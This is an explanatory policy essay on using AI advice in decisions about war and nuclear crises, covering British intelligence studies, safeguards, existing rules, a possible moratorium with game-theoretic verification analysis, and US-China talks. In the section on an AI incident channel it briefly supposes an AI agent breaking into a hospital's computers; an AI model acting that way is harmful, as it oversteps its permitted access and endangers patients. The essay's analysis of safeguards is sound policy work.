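A state that arms itself out of fear can look to its rival as if it is preparing to attack, so the rival arms too. In their brief for Erskine, Wheeler and Holmes call the ability to notice this "security dilemma sensibility", and suggest that AI could strengthen it by finding patterns in past and current events that analysts overlook. One of their test cases is Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that some Soviet officials feared was cover for a nuclear attack.

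The hypothetical minister's staff could use a model to generate questions, such as how the rival would interpret two brigades moving to the border. This is safer than using it to forecast, because a useless question wastes a few minutes, whereas a wrong probability could contribute to a war.

Software can also make fear worse. In the early 1980s the KGB ran a computer program that scored Soviet strength against American strength, and its falling scores may have added to Moscow's alarm. The program was much cruder than a modern model, but frightened officials could again build a system whose scores reflect their own assumptions. Wheeler and Holmes see a separate risk, that relying on data could displace the personal contact through which leaders come to trust each other.

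Karina Vold, of the University of Toronto, makes a broader case for what she calls non-autonomous AI, which helps people remember, plan and reason instead of acting by itself. Such a tool might compare more options than a general's staff could in an evening, or use his sleep and reaction times to warn him that he is too tired to judge well. The parts exist (smart watches already track sleep, for example), but the claim that they would improve a decision about war is conjecture. In her brief for Erskine, Vold also asks for regulation and continual monitoring. People who rely on such tools can lose skills, and software that models an officer's behaviour to improve his performance could also be used for surveillance or manipulation.

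### How senior British officials handled AI intelligence

Hughes and colleagues came closer than most researchers to testing advice on the people who receive it. They did the study at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute. The signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, commissioned it. Both have an interest in using AI, and one of the four researchers runs a company that works on combining people and machines.

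Between June 2023 and January 2024, the team held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly intelligence analysts and officials. It then ran a tabletop exercise on election security with 16 senior officials, who received assessments that drew on a fictitious machine-learning system.

The officials questioned the AI intelligence much harder than they normally question other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with models nobody could interpret, and they wanted other evidence to support the output. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They considered its output a reason to investigate, but not enough on its own for high-stakes action.

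This looks like the opposite of automation bias. But the officials faced no real threat of attack, and they knew that researchers were watching them, which Hughes and colleagues concede may have changed their behaviour. The exercise also exposed a different weakness, in that officials with technical knowledge led the conversation and left others out of parts of it. One participant felt unable to decide because they knew too little about AI. A cabinet might defer to its most technically confident member, who may not be the one who knows most about the rival.

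To convey uncertainty, the team would have analysts simplify the technical detail in stages. They would start with error rates and the origin of the training data, reduce these to the model's accuracy and past consistency, and finish with a single confidence rating. That rating would inform the standard wording of British assessments, including the Probability Yardstick, a scale on which 14 per cent is "highly unlikely" and 30 per cent is "unlikely".

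The method suits models with a long track record, but a model that forecasts wars has almost none, so its rating would have to come from its performance on easier tasks. An honest analyst would write "highly unlikely, with low confidence" and explain that the forecast depends on an uncertain base rate.

Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations:

- guidance on how to word AI-related uncertainty, and on when to tell decision-makers that AI was involved
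- assessments in plain language, with technical detail on request
- a review of the training that analysts need
- basic training for decision-makers and their staff
- short, optional expert briefings just before the gravest decisions
- formal accreditation of AI systems for intelligence work

Their interviewees generally thought that a final assessment need only state that AI had contributed, and need not mention every minor use. That would spare ministers unnecessary detail, but the analyst would decide which uses are minor, so the minister in the example might never learn about the filter.

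Britain has since acted on part of this agenda. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that requires defence organisations to manage their systems' risks and name people responsible for them. It does not govern the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which is part of the Cabinet Office, and it is not the accreditation scheme Hughes and colleagues wanted. British intelligence publishes little about its own use of AI, so outsiders would struggle to tell how many of the other recommendations it has adopted.

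### What can each safeguard catch?

**Limits on permitted uses** stop staff from giving a model a job it can't do. *AI for Military Decision Making*, an April 2025 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates predictions that follow from physical laws from predictions about people. A program can calculate where a missile will land, but there is no equation for what a rival president will do next. CSET wants commanders to decide when, where and in what circumstances staff may use a system. The report covers military operations, but the distinction matters even more in strategy, where most of the hard questions are about people.

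Limits on AI use offer little protection if the officials they bind can lift them. In September 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security revised its AI directive so that its chief AI officer can waive any requirement, including outright prohibitions. The directive covers the department's intelligence staff and national security systems. A civil-liberties lawyer told FedScoop, in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." The officer must consult colleagues, record the reasons and stay within the law, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. But nobody independent has to review the waiver, and it need not expire.

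Source trails help analysts catch summaries that misreport a document, and confidence statements help the minister avoid reading 14 per cent as a precise measurement. Neither would reveal an intercept that the filter had discarded.

**Independent assurance** would keep developers and users from approving their own systems. Assaad and Williams suggest a regulator like those that oversee nuclear safety, to check that experts have assessed the risks properly. One inspection would not be enough, because machine-learning models can get worse as conditions move away from those in their training data. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which this happened in 91 per cent of cases. CSET therefore recommends regularly recertifying the units that use such systems.

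Assurance also needs staff. Congress's audit agency reported that the Pentagon office charged since 2022 with overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

**Contract rights to inspect data** address supplier secrecy. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued standard terms under which buyers of language models can request documentation and, depending on the risk, information about training and evaluation. The terms implement a presidential order against "woke AI", but they also call for models to acknowledge uncertainty, which is useful in a threat assessment. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a complaint about an output. The minister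 expects an attack within ten days, so that clause could help only in a later crisis.

**Replaceable models** protect a government from depending on one company. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes that the state own the software around the model, including the rules, logs and approval steps, so that it can switch to another supplier's model or return to an older version. The paper suggests asking whether a mission could continue if a supplier withdrew. The Pentagon would have struggled to meet that test, since it gave its forces 180 days to remove Claude. The design is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiment. Different models also gave very different advice in simulated crises, so a quick replacement could change the recommendation during a real crisis.

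**Trained users** are less likely to misunderstand what an AI system can do. CSET wants operators to pass an examination before they use such a system in lethal operations. A short course for ministers is a weaker safeguard, since a little knowledge may make them trust the system more.

**A second assessment made without AI** is the safeguard most likely to catch a wrong forecast, because it brings new evidence. Suppose the AI-assisted team wrongly judges whether an attack is coming in 10 per cent of crises, and a team working from the original documents does so in 20 per cent. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 2 per cent of crises. They disagree in 26 per cent, and the minister can look harder at those cases. If the second team sees the model's page first and copies half of its mistakes, both are wrong in 6 per cent. The second assessment therefore protects better when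 the team completes it before seeing the model's page.

**After-action review** is meant to stop the same error from happening twice. CSET proposes that a designated officer in each unit record faults and user mistakes, as the armed forces already do for accidents. A review could show that the forecast had changed after an update, or that the minister never saw the second team's dissent.

### Do current rules cover advice?

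Most of the rules written specifically for military AI deal with weapons. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, points out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy, 3000.09, doesn't extend to software that analyses intelligence or gives commanders ranked options. General standards for intelligence analysis do cover advice, because they apply whatever tools the analyst used.

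| Rule | What it governs | Does it cover advice to leaders? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | No |
| US Intelligence Community Directive 203 | Analysis by intelligence agencies | Yes, but not the armed forces' own planning software |
| US Homeland Security Directive 139-08 | That department's AI, including its intelligence work | Partly; an official can waive it |
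| Pentagon contract terms, October 2026 | Purchases of language models | Partly, through documentation |
| UK Common Analytical Standards | Intelligence assessments | Yes, without technical tests for AI |
| UK JSP 936 | AI in defence | Yes, within defence |
| NATO principles of responsible use | Allies' military AI | In principle; each ally applies them itself |

The contract terms may have a large gap, because the White House memorandum behind them exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it there too, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. The Pentagon has set stricter rules for software development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September, AI services that help write the Pentagon's proprietary software have had to allow official audits,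 and software teams have had to record the models, versions and main datasets they used. The Pentagon could therefore have better records of how developers wrote a program that ranks options for war than of how the program produced its advice.

It is also unclear how much of President Biden's 2024 framework for national security AI survives President Trump's June 2026 directive, which told the same agencies to adopt AI faster. Biden's framework barred agencies from removing the human from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. This covered advice as well as launch, but required only that a person be involved. Britain promises to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons, which also leaves AI free to inform the decision.

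NATO's 2021 principles include accountability, traceability and reliability. They apply to AI in general, so they could cover a threat assessment, but NATO has no inspector who can make an ally comply.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants AI to support people's decisions about force without replacing them. It seeks bans on some autonomous weapons but has not asked for a general ban on AI decision support. It is concerned with how wars are fought and takes no side on whether a state should start one. Hinds (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, urges precaution over AI in military decisions. She is a legal adviser at the Red Cross but was writing in a personal capacity.

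War on the Rocks argues that rules limited to military operations also don't cover the intelligence agencies that collect and sort information. To close part of that gap, Erskine proposes new international norms on whether, when and how leaders may use AI to judge whether to go to war.

### Which safeguards survive a crisis?

A ministry can test a model, negotiate access to its data and restrict its uses months before a crisis, and these safeguards still apply when time is short. But they can't show whether a forecast made during the crisis is right. To check that, someone has to read the sources or make a second assessment at the time.

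With ten days, the minister has time for both. She could give a second team two days with the original reports and still have a week to call the rival's capital. Checking by hand could use up the time that AI saves, as Hughes and colleagues warn, but the checks would be worth the time. Neil Renic makes a similar point in his brief for Erskine, comparing decision-making without slack to the supply chains that broke down during the COVID-19 pandemic. He argues that some inefficiency leaves people room to respond when something happens that the software can't handle.

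With ten minutes, the minister has time for neither. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may already move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A nuclear warning leaves even less room for error. The minister would have to rely on earlier tests, which are least convincing for such rare events.

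A general pause could also lead staff who are used to a language model to turn to an unofficial one, which would leave no log and might expose secrets. This risk is plausible, though nobody seems to have measured it. A defence ministry could reduce it by keeping approved tools for translation and search available during the pause. In 2023 the US Space Force, concerned about data security, told staff to stop using web-based generative AI on government systems until it had approved the tools, which gave it time to check them.

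A pause would also leave human error unchanged. Britain's analytical standards grew out of Lord Butler's 2004 review, which found that key judgements about Iraq's weapons had not properly reflected the limits of the intelligence. People made that mistake without AI. A model used to argue the opposite case might have helped, if people had taken its arguments seriously. But it might also have repeated the error because, as Hughes and colleagues point out, a system trained on past assessments tends towards their conclusions.

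### A pause for the gravest uses

A narrower moratorium could cover only the uses with the weakest safeguards. Speakers at a 2025 workshop on AI and nuclear weapons suggested a way to identify them: they worried more about outputs that support a rapid decision and that nobody can validate than about outputs that people can validate without time pressure (Federation of American Scientists [FAS], 2025).

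By that standard, a government might bar AI from estimating whether a nuclear attack is under way, from ranking responses to one, and from any decision to strike first that leaders must make within hours. It could still allow AI for translation, document search and peacetime planning. It could also allow AI to be used on the questions about a rival's fear that interest Wheeler and Holmes, since leaders had time to think about such questions during the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis.

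People who disagree about AI in general might accept this line. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that no field is better suited to the precautionary principle than nuclear operations, because no simulation can capture how the whole command system would behave in a real crisis. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, writes for the conservative Heritage Foundation and wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how wars escalate. Yet he too thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. His position is compatible with a narrow pause if the studies take place in peacetime, but he hasn't asked for one.

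RSIS is concerned that AI support could weaken a person's sense of responsibility for a nuclear launch and make them more willing to fire. This idea is untested, but a launch would do so much harm that a government might reasonably act before it had proof.

The narrow pause would sacrifice less than a general one because the benefits it gives up are mostly speculative. Its main difficulty is deciding when it applies. A slow crisis can become a fast one overnight, and the minister's staff would have to know in advance when to take the forecast off her page. If the pause also covered the filter, her analysts would have to practise sorting the material by hand before the crisis began.

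## Could states agree on a moratorium and verify it?

A government could adopt a narrow pause by itself, but its officials would hesitate if they believed that AI advice gave its users an advantage. They would also suspect that a rival that promised to stop might continue in secret. An agreement between states therefore depends on how large the advantage is and how likely each side is to catch the other cheating.

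### Two states and a promise

Suppose the defence minister's country and its rival each decide whether to pause AI advice on nuclear warnings and first strikes. The table gives invented scores for how well each outcome would serve each country.

| | The rival pauses | The rival uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| The minister's country pauses | 3 each | 0 for the minister's country, 4 for the rival |
| The minister's country uses AI | 4 for the minister's country, 0 for the rival | 1 each |

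If the rival pauses, the minister's country scores 4 by using AI and 3 by pausing. If the rival uses AI, the minister's country scores 1 by using it too and 0 by pausing. Using AI is better either way, and the rival can make the same calculation, so both use it and score 1, even though each would score 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing Daily, used the same term to explain why neither China nor the United States signed a declaration on military AI in February 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

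Now suppose both countries promise to pause, and if either catches the other cheating, both go back to using AI and score 1. Let d be the chance of catching a cheat in time. A country that cheats on an honest rival scores 4 with probability 1 − d and 1 with probability d, which averages 4 − 3d. A country that keeps the promise scores 3. Keeping the promise is therefore at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 4 − 3d, or when d is at least one third.

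That threshold is enough only if the minister is certain that her rival is honest. Let q be the chance that the rival is honest. If she pauses, she scores 3 against an honest rival and an average of d against a cheat, or 3q + d(1 − q). If she cheats, she scores (4 − 3d)q + (1 − q). Pausing is at least as good when q is at least (1 − d)/2d, so good detection can make up for a lot of distrust. With a detection chance of one third, any doubt about the rival makes cheating the better choice. With a detection chance of one half, she has to believe that the rival is at least 50 per cent likely to be honest. With a detection chance of 80 per cent, 12.5 per cent is enough.

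### If the advice gives no advantage

The scores so far assume that AI helps whoever uses it, which nobody has shown for forecasts of war. Suppose instead that the advice is unreliable. A country that uses it alone then risks going to war by mistake, so it scores 2. The country that paused also scores 2, because it would have to fight in that war. If both use AI, they still score 1 each. Pausing now scores 3 instead of 2 if the rival pauses, and 2 instead of 1 if it doesn't. Neither side needs to watch the other, since a country that cheated would mainly harm itself.

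A government may not know which set of scores is right. If it thinks the advice works with probability p, using AI against a rival that has paused scores 4p + 2(1 − p) on average, or 2 + 2p, which is more than 3 whenever p is above one half. No ministry has a long enough record of crises to measure p, so officials would have to guess it from tests on easier tasks and what suppliers tell them. They might also treat a rival's refusal to pause as evidence that the rival knows the software works.

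The temptation to cheat also varies by task. Filtering saves a ministry hundreds of hours in the invented crisis, so a country that kept its filter while its rival gave one up would probably benefit. The benefit of a 14 per cent forecast is much more doubtful. States therefore have less reason to cheat on a moratorium that covers only forecasts and ranked options than on one that covers every use. They could reduce the temptation further by publishing tests in which models gave bad or unstable advice, though a suspicious rival might distrust their motives for publishing.

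### Two moratoriums on things that others can see

The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, a year after the Soviet Union announced its own halt. France and China continued until 1996, when all five recognised nuclear powers signed a treaty banning such tests. The treaty has never entered into force, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. But Simon Cleobury, who heads arms control at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argued in a 2024 paper for RSIS that not testing has become an international norm, so a state that broke it would face much more serious political consequences than before.

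Other states can detect most nuclear tests for themselves. An underground explosion of one kiloton, about a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb, shakes the ground like an earthquake of magnitude 4. A worldwide network of monitoring stations recorded North Korea's first test in 2006, which was probably smaller. Very small explosions are harder to detect. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably carrying some out, which Russia denied. Even for nuclear explosions, the two countries had no inspection system that could settle the dispute.

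The test moratorium also required little sacrifice from the United States, the country Saltini takes as her model. By 1992 it had carried out more than 1,000 tests, and it could maintain its weapons with the data from them and with computer simulations. Armed forces, by contrast, are only beginning to adopt AI. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, lists the wish to stay flexible at an early stage of adoption among the obstacles to agreement.

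The pledges against anti-satellite missile tests are more recent. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile and scattered more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. The following April, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of this kind. More than 30 other states have since done the same, but China, Russia and India have not. Cleobury writes that no country opposes the idea in principle, but that some don't want to support an American initiative. China and Russia voted against it at the United Nations in December 2022.

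The American pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests was easy to check because it was narrow. It banned only the tests, which leave debris in orbit for years, and let the United States keep the missiles. A similar pledge on AI would have to cover something outsiders could observe, such as a weapon firing without approval, and they could not observe a minister reading an AI forecast.

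A better comparison may be with the moratoriums on producing uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons, which France, Russia, Britain and the United States all have. Cleobury concedes that it is hard to know whether these states have stopped, and notes that their example has not persuaded China or Pakistan to negotiate a treaty. Even so, producing this material is harder to hide than using AI advice, because it requires a large industrial site with workers, deliveries and waste.

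Distrust can also prevent a moratorium from starting. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, accusing Russia of having already broken it. Russia then proposed that both sides refrain from deploying such missiles, and the United States refused. A government has little reason to accept a moratorium if it believes the other side is already doing what the moratorium would ban.

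### What could inspectors find?

Unlike a nuclear test, an AI forecast produces no tremor or debris that other states could detect. It also needs little hardware. A language model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two specialised chips. Suppose a ministry wanted this model to read all 40,000 items from the week of the invented crisis, each about 1,000 fragments of text long. At two calculations per weight for each fragment, that would take 5.6 × 10¹⁸ calculations. One server with eight chips, each doing 3 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, would finish in about 40 minutes and draw roughly as much power as three or four electric ovens. Satellites can spot the enormous data centres where companies train new models, but a ministry that uses an existing model doesn't need one.

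States could begin by declaring which AI systems they use in strategic decisions and which they have switched off. Declarations would reveal differences in how states understand the moratorium. If one state lists its filtering software and another doesn't, diplomats can discuss whether the moratorium covers filters before anyone makes an accusation. A declaration would also make a later lie easier to prove, but it could not reveal a system that a state had left out.

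Inspectors could visit the offices named in a declaration and look for others. Suppose a state has 200 offices where a model could run, and it cheats in one of them. Inspectors who visit 20 at random have a 10 per cent chance of visiting that office. They would have to visit 67 to reach the one-third threshold, or 134 if they recognised the model only half the time. Repeated visits would help detect a system that a state uses all year, but not one that staff switch on only for a ten-day crisis.

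Even in the right office, inspectors might not be able to tell whether a server was being used for forbidden work. The same server can translate documents, which a narrow pause would allow, and rank options for a nuclear response, which it would forbid. To find out, inspectors would have to read the staff's questions to the model and its answers, which would expose the state's intelligence sources and war plans to its enemy. A less intrusive check would be to invite foreign observers to a crisis exercise in which staff sort warnings and draft options without AI. The observers could confirm that the staff know how to work that way, but not that they would do so in a real crisis.

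Nuclear command posts are a little easier to check than ordinary offices, because a state has far fewer of them and already controls which machines connect to them. But no nuclear power is likely to let a rival's engineers examine its warning system, because they might learn how to blind it.

Logs would reveal less to the other side. Software can record every use of a model and add to each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. If anyone later deletes or changes an entry, the codes no longer match. A state could give its rival the latest code each day without showing the entries. After a dispute, a neutral examiner could check the full log against those codes and establish whether the model had ranked any options. This method can prove that nobody altered a declared machine's log, but it can't detect the use of an undeclared machine.

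*Whistleblowers* are the most likely to expose a secret system, because they know where it is. If ten people know about it and each has an independent 4 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is just over one third. But people rarely decide independently, and frightened staff may all stay silent. The chance also depends heavily on the country. American suppliers have argued with the Pentagon in open court, and American officials talk to journalists. A Chinese engineer who revealed a military programme would take a much greater risk.

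A rival's spies could also find the system, but the rival might lose its source if it published their evidence. It could also accuse an honest state by mistake. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a false accusation will end the pause, a state that keeps its promise scores 2.8 on average instead of 3, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from one third to 40 per cent. A method that catches more cheats by accusing more honest states can therefore weaken the agreement.

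None of these methods would give much assurance that a cabinet office was complying. Used together, they might do so for a small number of declared nuclear sites, at least if the state wanted to be believed. *Saltini* left verification to talks during the pause. That is a sensible way to begin, but it would require the most trust at the start, when states knew least about one another's compliance.

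### What have states agreed so far?

States have agreed on a principle of human control, and most support further talks, but they have not agreed to halt anything. Cleobury calls the November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear decisions "a form of moratorium", and says the same of a similar pledge by Britain, France and the United States in 2022. But neither pledge required a government to stop using any system.

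The broadest attempt at agreement outside the United Nations has been a series of summits on the responsible use of military AI. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Jin reports in Geopolitechs that 85 countries took part and 35 signed the closing declaration. The Chinese delegate, Li Chijiang, told the meeting that weapons should always remain under human control and that China would not join an AI arms race. He also said China would keep introducing AI into its armed forces.

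A committee of the United Nations General Assembly approved the first resolution on military AI in November 2024, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The Assembly adopted another in December 2025, along with its new text on AI in NC3, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

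| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, in committee, November 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | North Korea, Russia |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in NC3, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

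Support for discussing military AI barely changed in a year, except that the United States joined the opponents. The nuclear resolution did much worse among the states it concerns, with six of the nine nuclear-armed states voting against it. China, India and Pakistan did not. Britain and France have promised to keep humans in control, so they may have objected to the resolution's wording rather than the idea. It presents human control as a demand to be met until nuclear weapons are totally eliminated.

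The 2025 resolution on military AI led to three days of informal exchanges in Geneva from 15 June 2026, the first such meeting under UN auspices. The United States did not attend. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants discussed measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia's representative adamantly opposed anything binding, and the meeting reached no consensus on what to do. Participants also discussed software that recommends courses of action to commanders, but none of the measures Klare lists would stop such software from advising a head of government.

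South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked states to prepare proposals over the following months for the General Assembly's autumn session. In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) think the Geneva exchanges could grow into a single permanent forum, but they expect the great powers' reluctance to make that difficult.

States are divided even on civilian AI. In another vote, in late November 2026, a UN committee approved a Russian draft on the subject by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union objected to the draft and that 47 states abstained. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, puts the abstentions at 42. The draft explicitly excludes military uses, so it would not apply to AI advice on war.

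### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have talked more since then, though mostly about accidents. China suggested AI as an area for cooperation when Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but no talks followed, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). In Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, as described in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) from CISS, Tsinghua University's security research centre.

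In September the United States and China announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House and the Chinese State Council described it in almost identical sentences, except that the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", where the State Council wrote "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The channel was one item in an eight-point agreement that also covered tariffs, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. A trade dispute between the two countries may therefore weaken it.

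An incident channel suits visible failures, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree how bad an incident must be before they tell each other. Bad advice would be hard to report this way. If a model wrongly raised the forecast of an attack from 14 to 30 per cent and a minister put her forces on alert, nobody would know an incident had happened.

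Shortly before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed more specific limits in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua have run since 2019. Sisson argued that, in both the US and China, only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Jiang proposed red lines against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems, as well as a military hotline for AI incidents.

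These proposals would allow AI to give advice as long as a person gave the order. Only Jiang's call for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" could also cover advice. He wants the definition so that the two countries can't use the same words for different levels of autonomy. Negotiators would have to agree on whether a president has meaningful control if he has four minutes to decide, only software has assessed the warning, and software has ranked his options. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

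That definition became more urgent after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is wider than the 2024 statement, because it covers conventional war as well as nuclear weapons. But in the Chinese state news agency's account, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should keep AI under human control, with no mention of military decisions.

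Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Under Bessent's wording, the minister's country would already comply, because she reads the page before she gives the order. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an Arms Control Association editorial, Kimball complains that nuclear states have never held sustained discussions on how each would put human control into practice. He suggests that their engineers also discuss automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation.

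### The case against restraint

Bessent's remarks help explain why states agree on human control more easily than on a pause. He said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Each side gives up little by agreeing that a person must approve an attack, whereas a moratorium would require each to give up software that its officers believe is useful. Trump has also warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage.

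Distrust of China makes a moratorium look riskier. *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, published by the US Defense Department's Irregular Warfare Center, accuses Beijing of "building the capabilities while declining to define the limits". It cites a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that found that the Chinese armed forces were using language models to evaluate threat patterns. Critics also point to China's behaviour in past crises. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on the military hotline. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have decided how to respond, which can take days.

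Suppose that China has a 50 per cent chance of catching the United States cheating, because Americans leak and sue, while the United States has only a 10 per cent chance of catching China. On the invented scores, cheating would then be worth an average of 2.5 to the United States and 3.7 to China, compared with 3 for keeping the promise. An American official who believed these numbers would reject the deal, even though the United States would have honoured it. The think tank cep argues similarly in *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* that Western states can defend stricter human control on strategic grounds only if they pair it with commitments that others can verify.

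Chinese officials also have reasons to be suspicious. According to Jin, Washington avoids international rules to protect its lead, while Beijing fears that the proposed rules would freeze that lead before China can catch up. The Beijing Daily is a Communist Party newspaper, so its description of American motives is not neutral. But if both governments think a pause would mainly benefit the other, the talks could fail even if neither plans to cheat.

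Another objection is that AI changes faster than diplomats can write rules. Perry World House considers this overstated, because the rules only have to keep pace with armed forces, which are slow to adopt the technology. An agreement made now would therefore govern systems that change over years rather than months. This argument is more convincing for nuclear command, where equipment often stays in service for decades, than for a headquarters where officers can open a new model in a browser. Perry World House adds that companies already publish some of their testing standards, so negotiators could refer to those without revealing secret programmes.

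Even a perfect agreement between the United States and China would not bind Russia, which has opposed binding measures, or the other six nuclear states. If Russia kept using AI in its warning systems, American officials would have a reason to do the same.

### Why a rival's caution is worth having

The reply to these objections is that better software can't protect either side from the other's mistakes. If a Chinese warning system falsely reports an American attack, the United States is in danger however good its own models are. Perry World House thinks states may therefore find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear forces than on other military AI or other nuclear issues, and CNAS argues that talks on the subject would serve American interests.

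Suppose, in another invented example, that AI in each country's warning system adds a 1 per cent chance a year of a mistaken nuclear launch, or about 2 per cent for the two systems together. A country that pauses alone halves this added danger to itself, and if both pause, the added danger disappears. In the original table, a country that paused alone gained nothing, but here it gets half the benefit of a joint pause and has a good reason to hope that the other side will follow.

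This holds only while leaders fear a mistaken war more than a surprise attack. A country that thinks an enemy could destroy most of its missiles on the ground may accept more false alarms in exchange for more warning time. Its rival could reduce that fear by making a surprise attack less plausible, but the two countries would then have to negotiate over missiles and submarines as well as software.

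Some Chinese researchers favour moving slowly for reasons like these. Tsinghua's CISS recommends that the two countries deepen the principles they already share on military AI before starting detailed military talks, and treats human control of nuclear weapons as the foundation. CNAS would move faster and bring in working-level experts on nuclear operations. Those experts could start by comparing which tasks each side already keeps away from AI. This would not require inspectors, and each side would learn whether the other takes "human control" to include the advice a leader receives.
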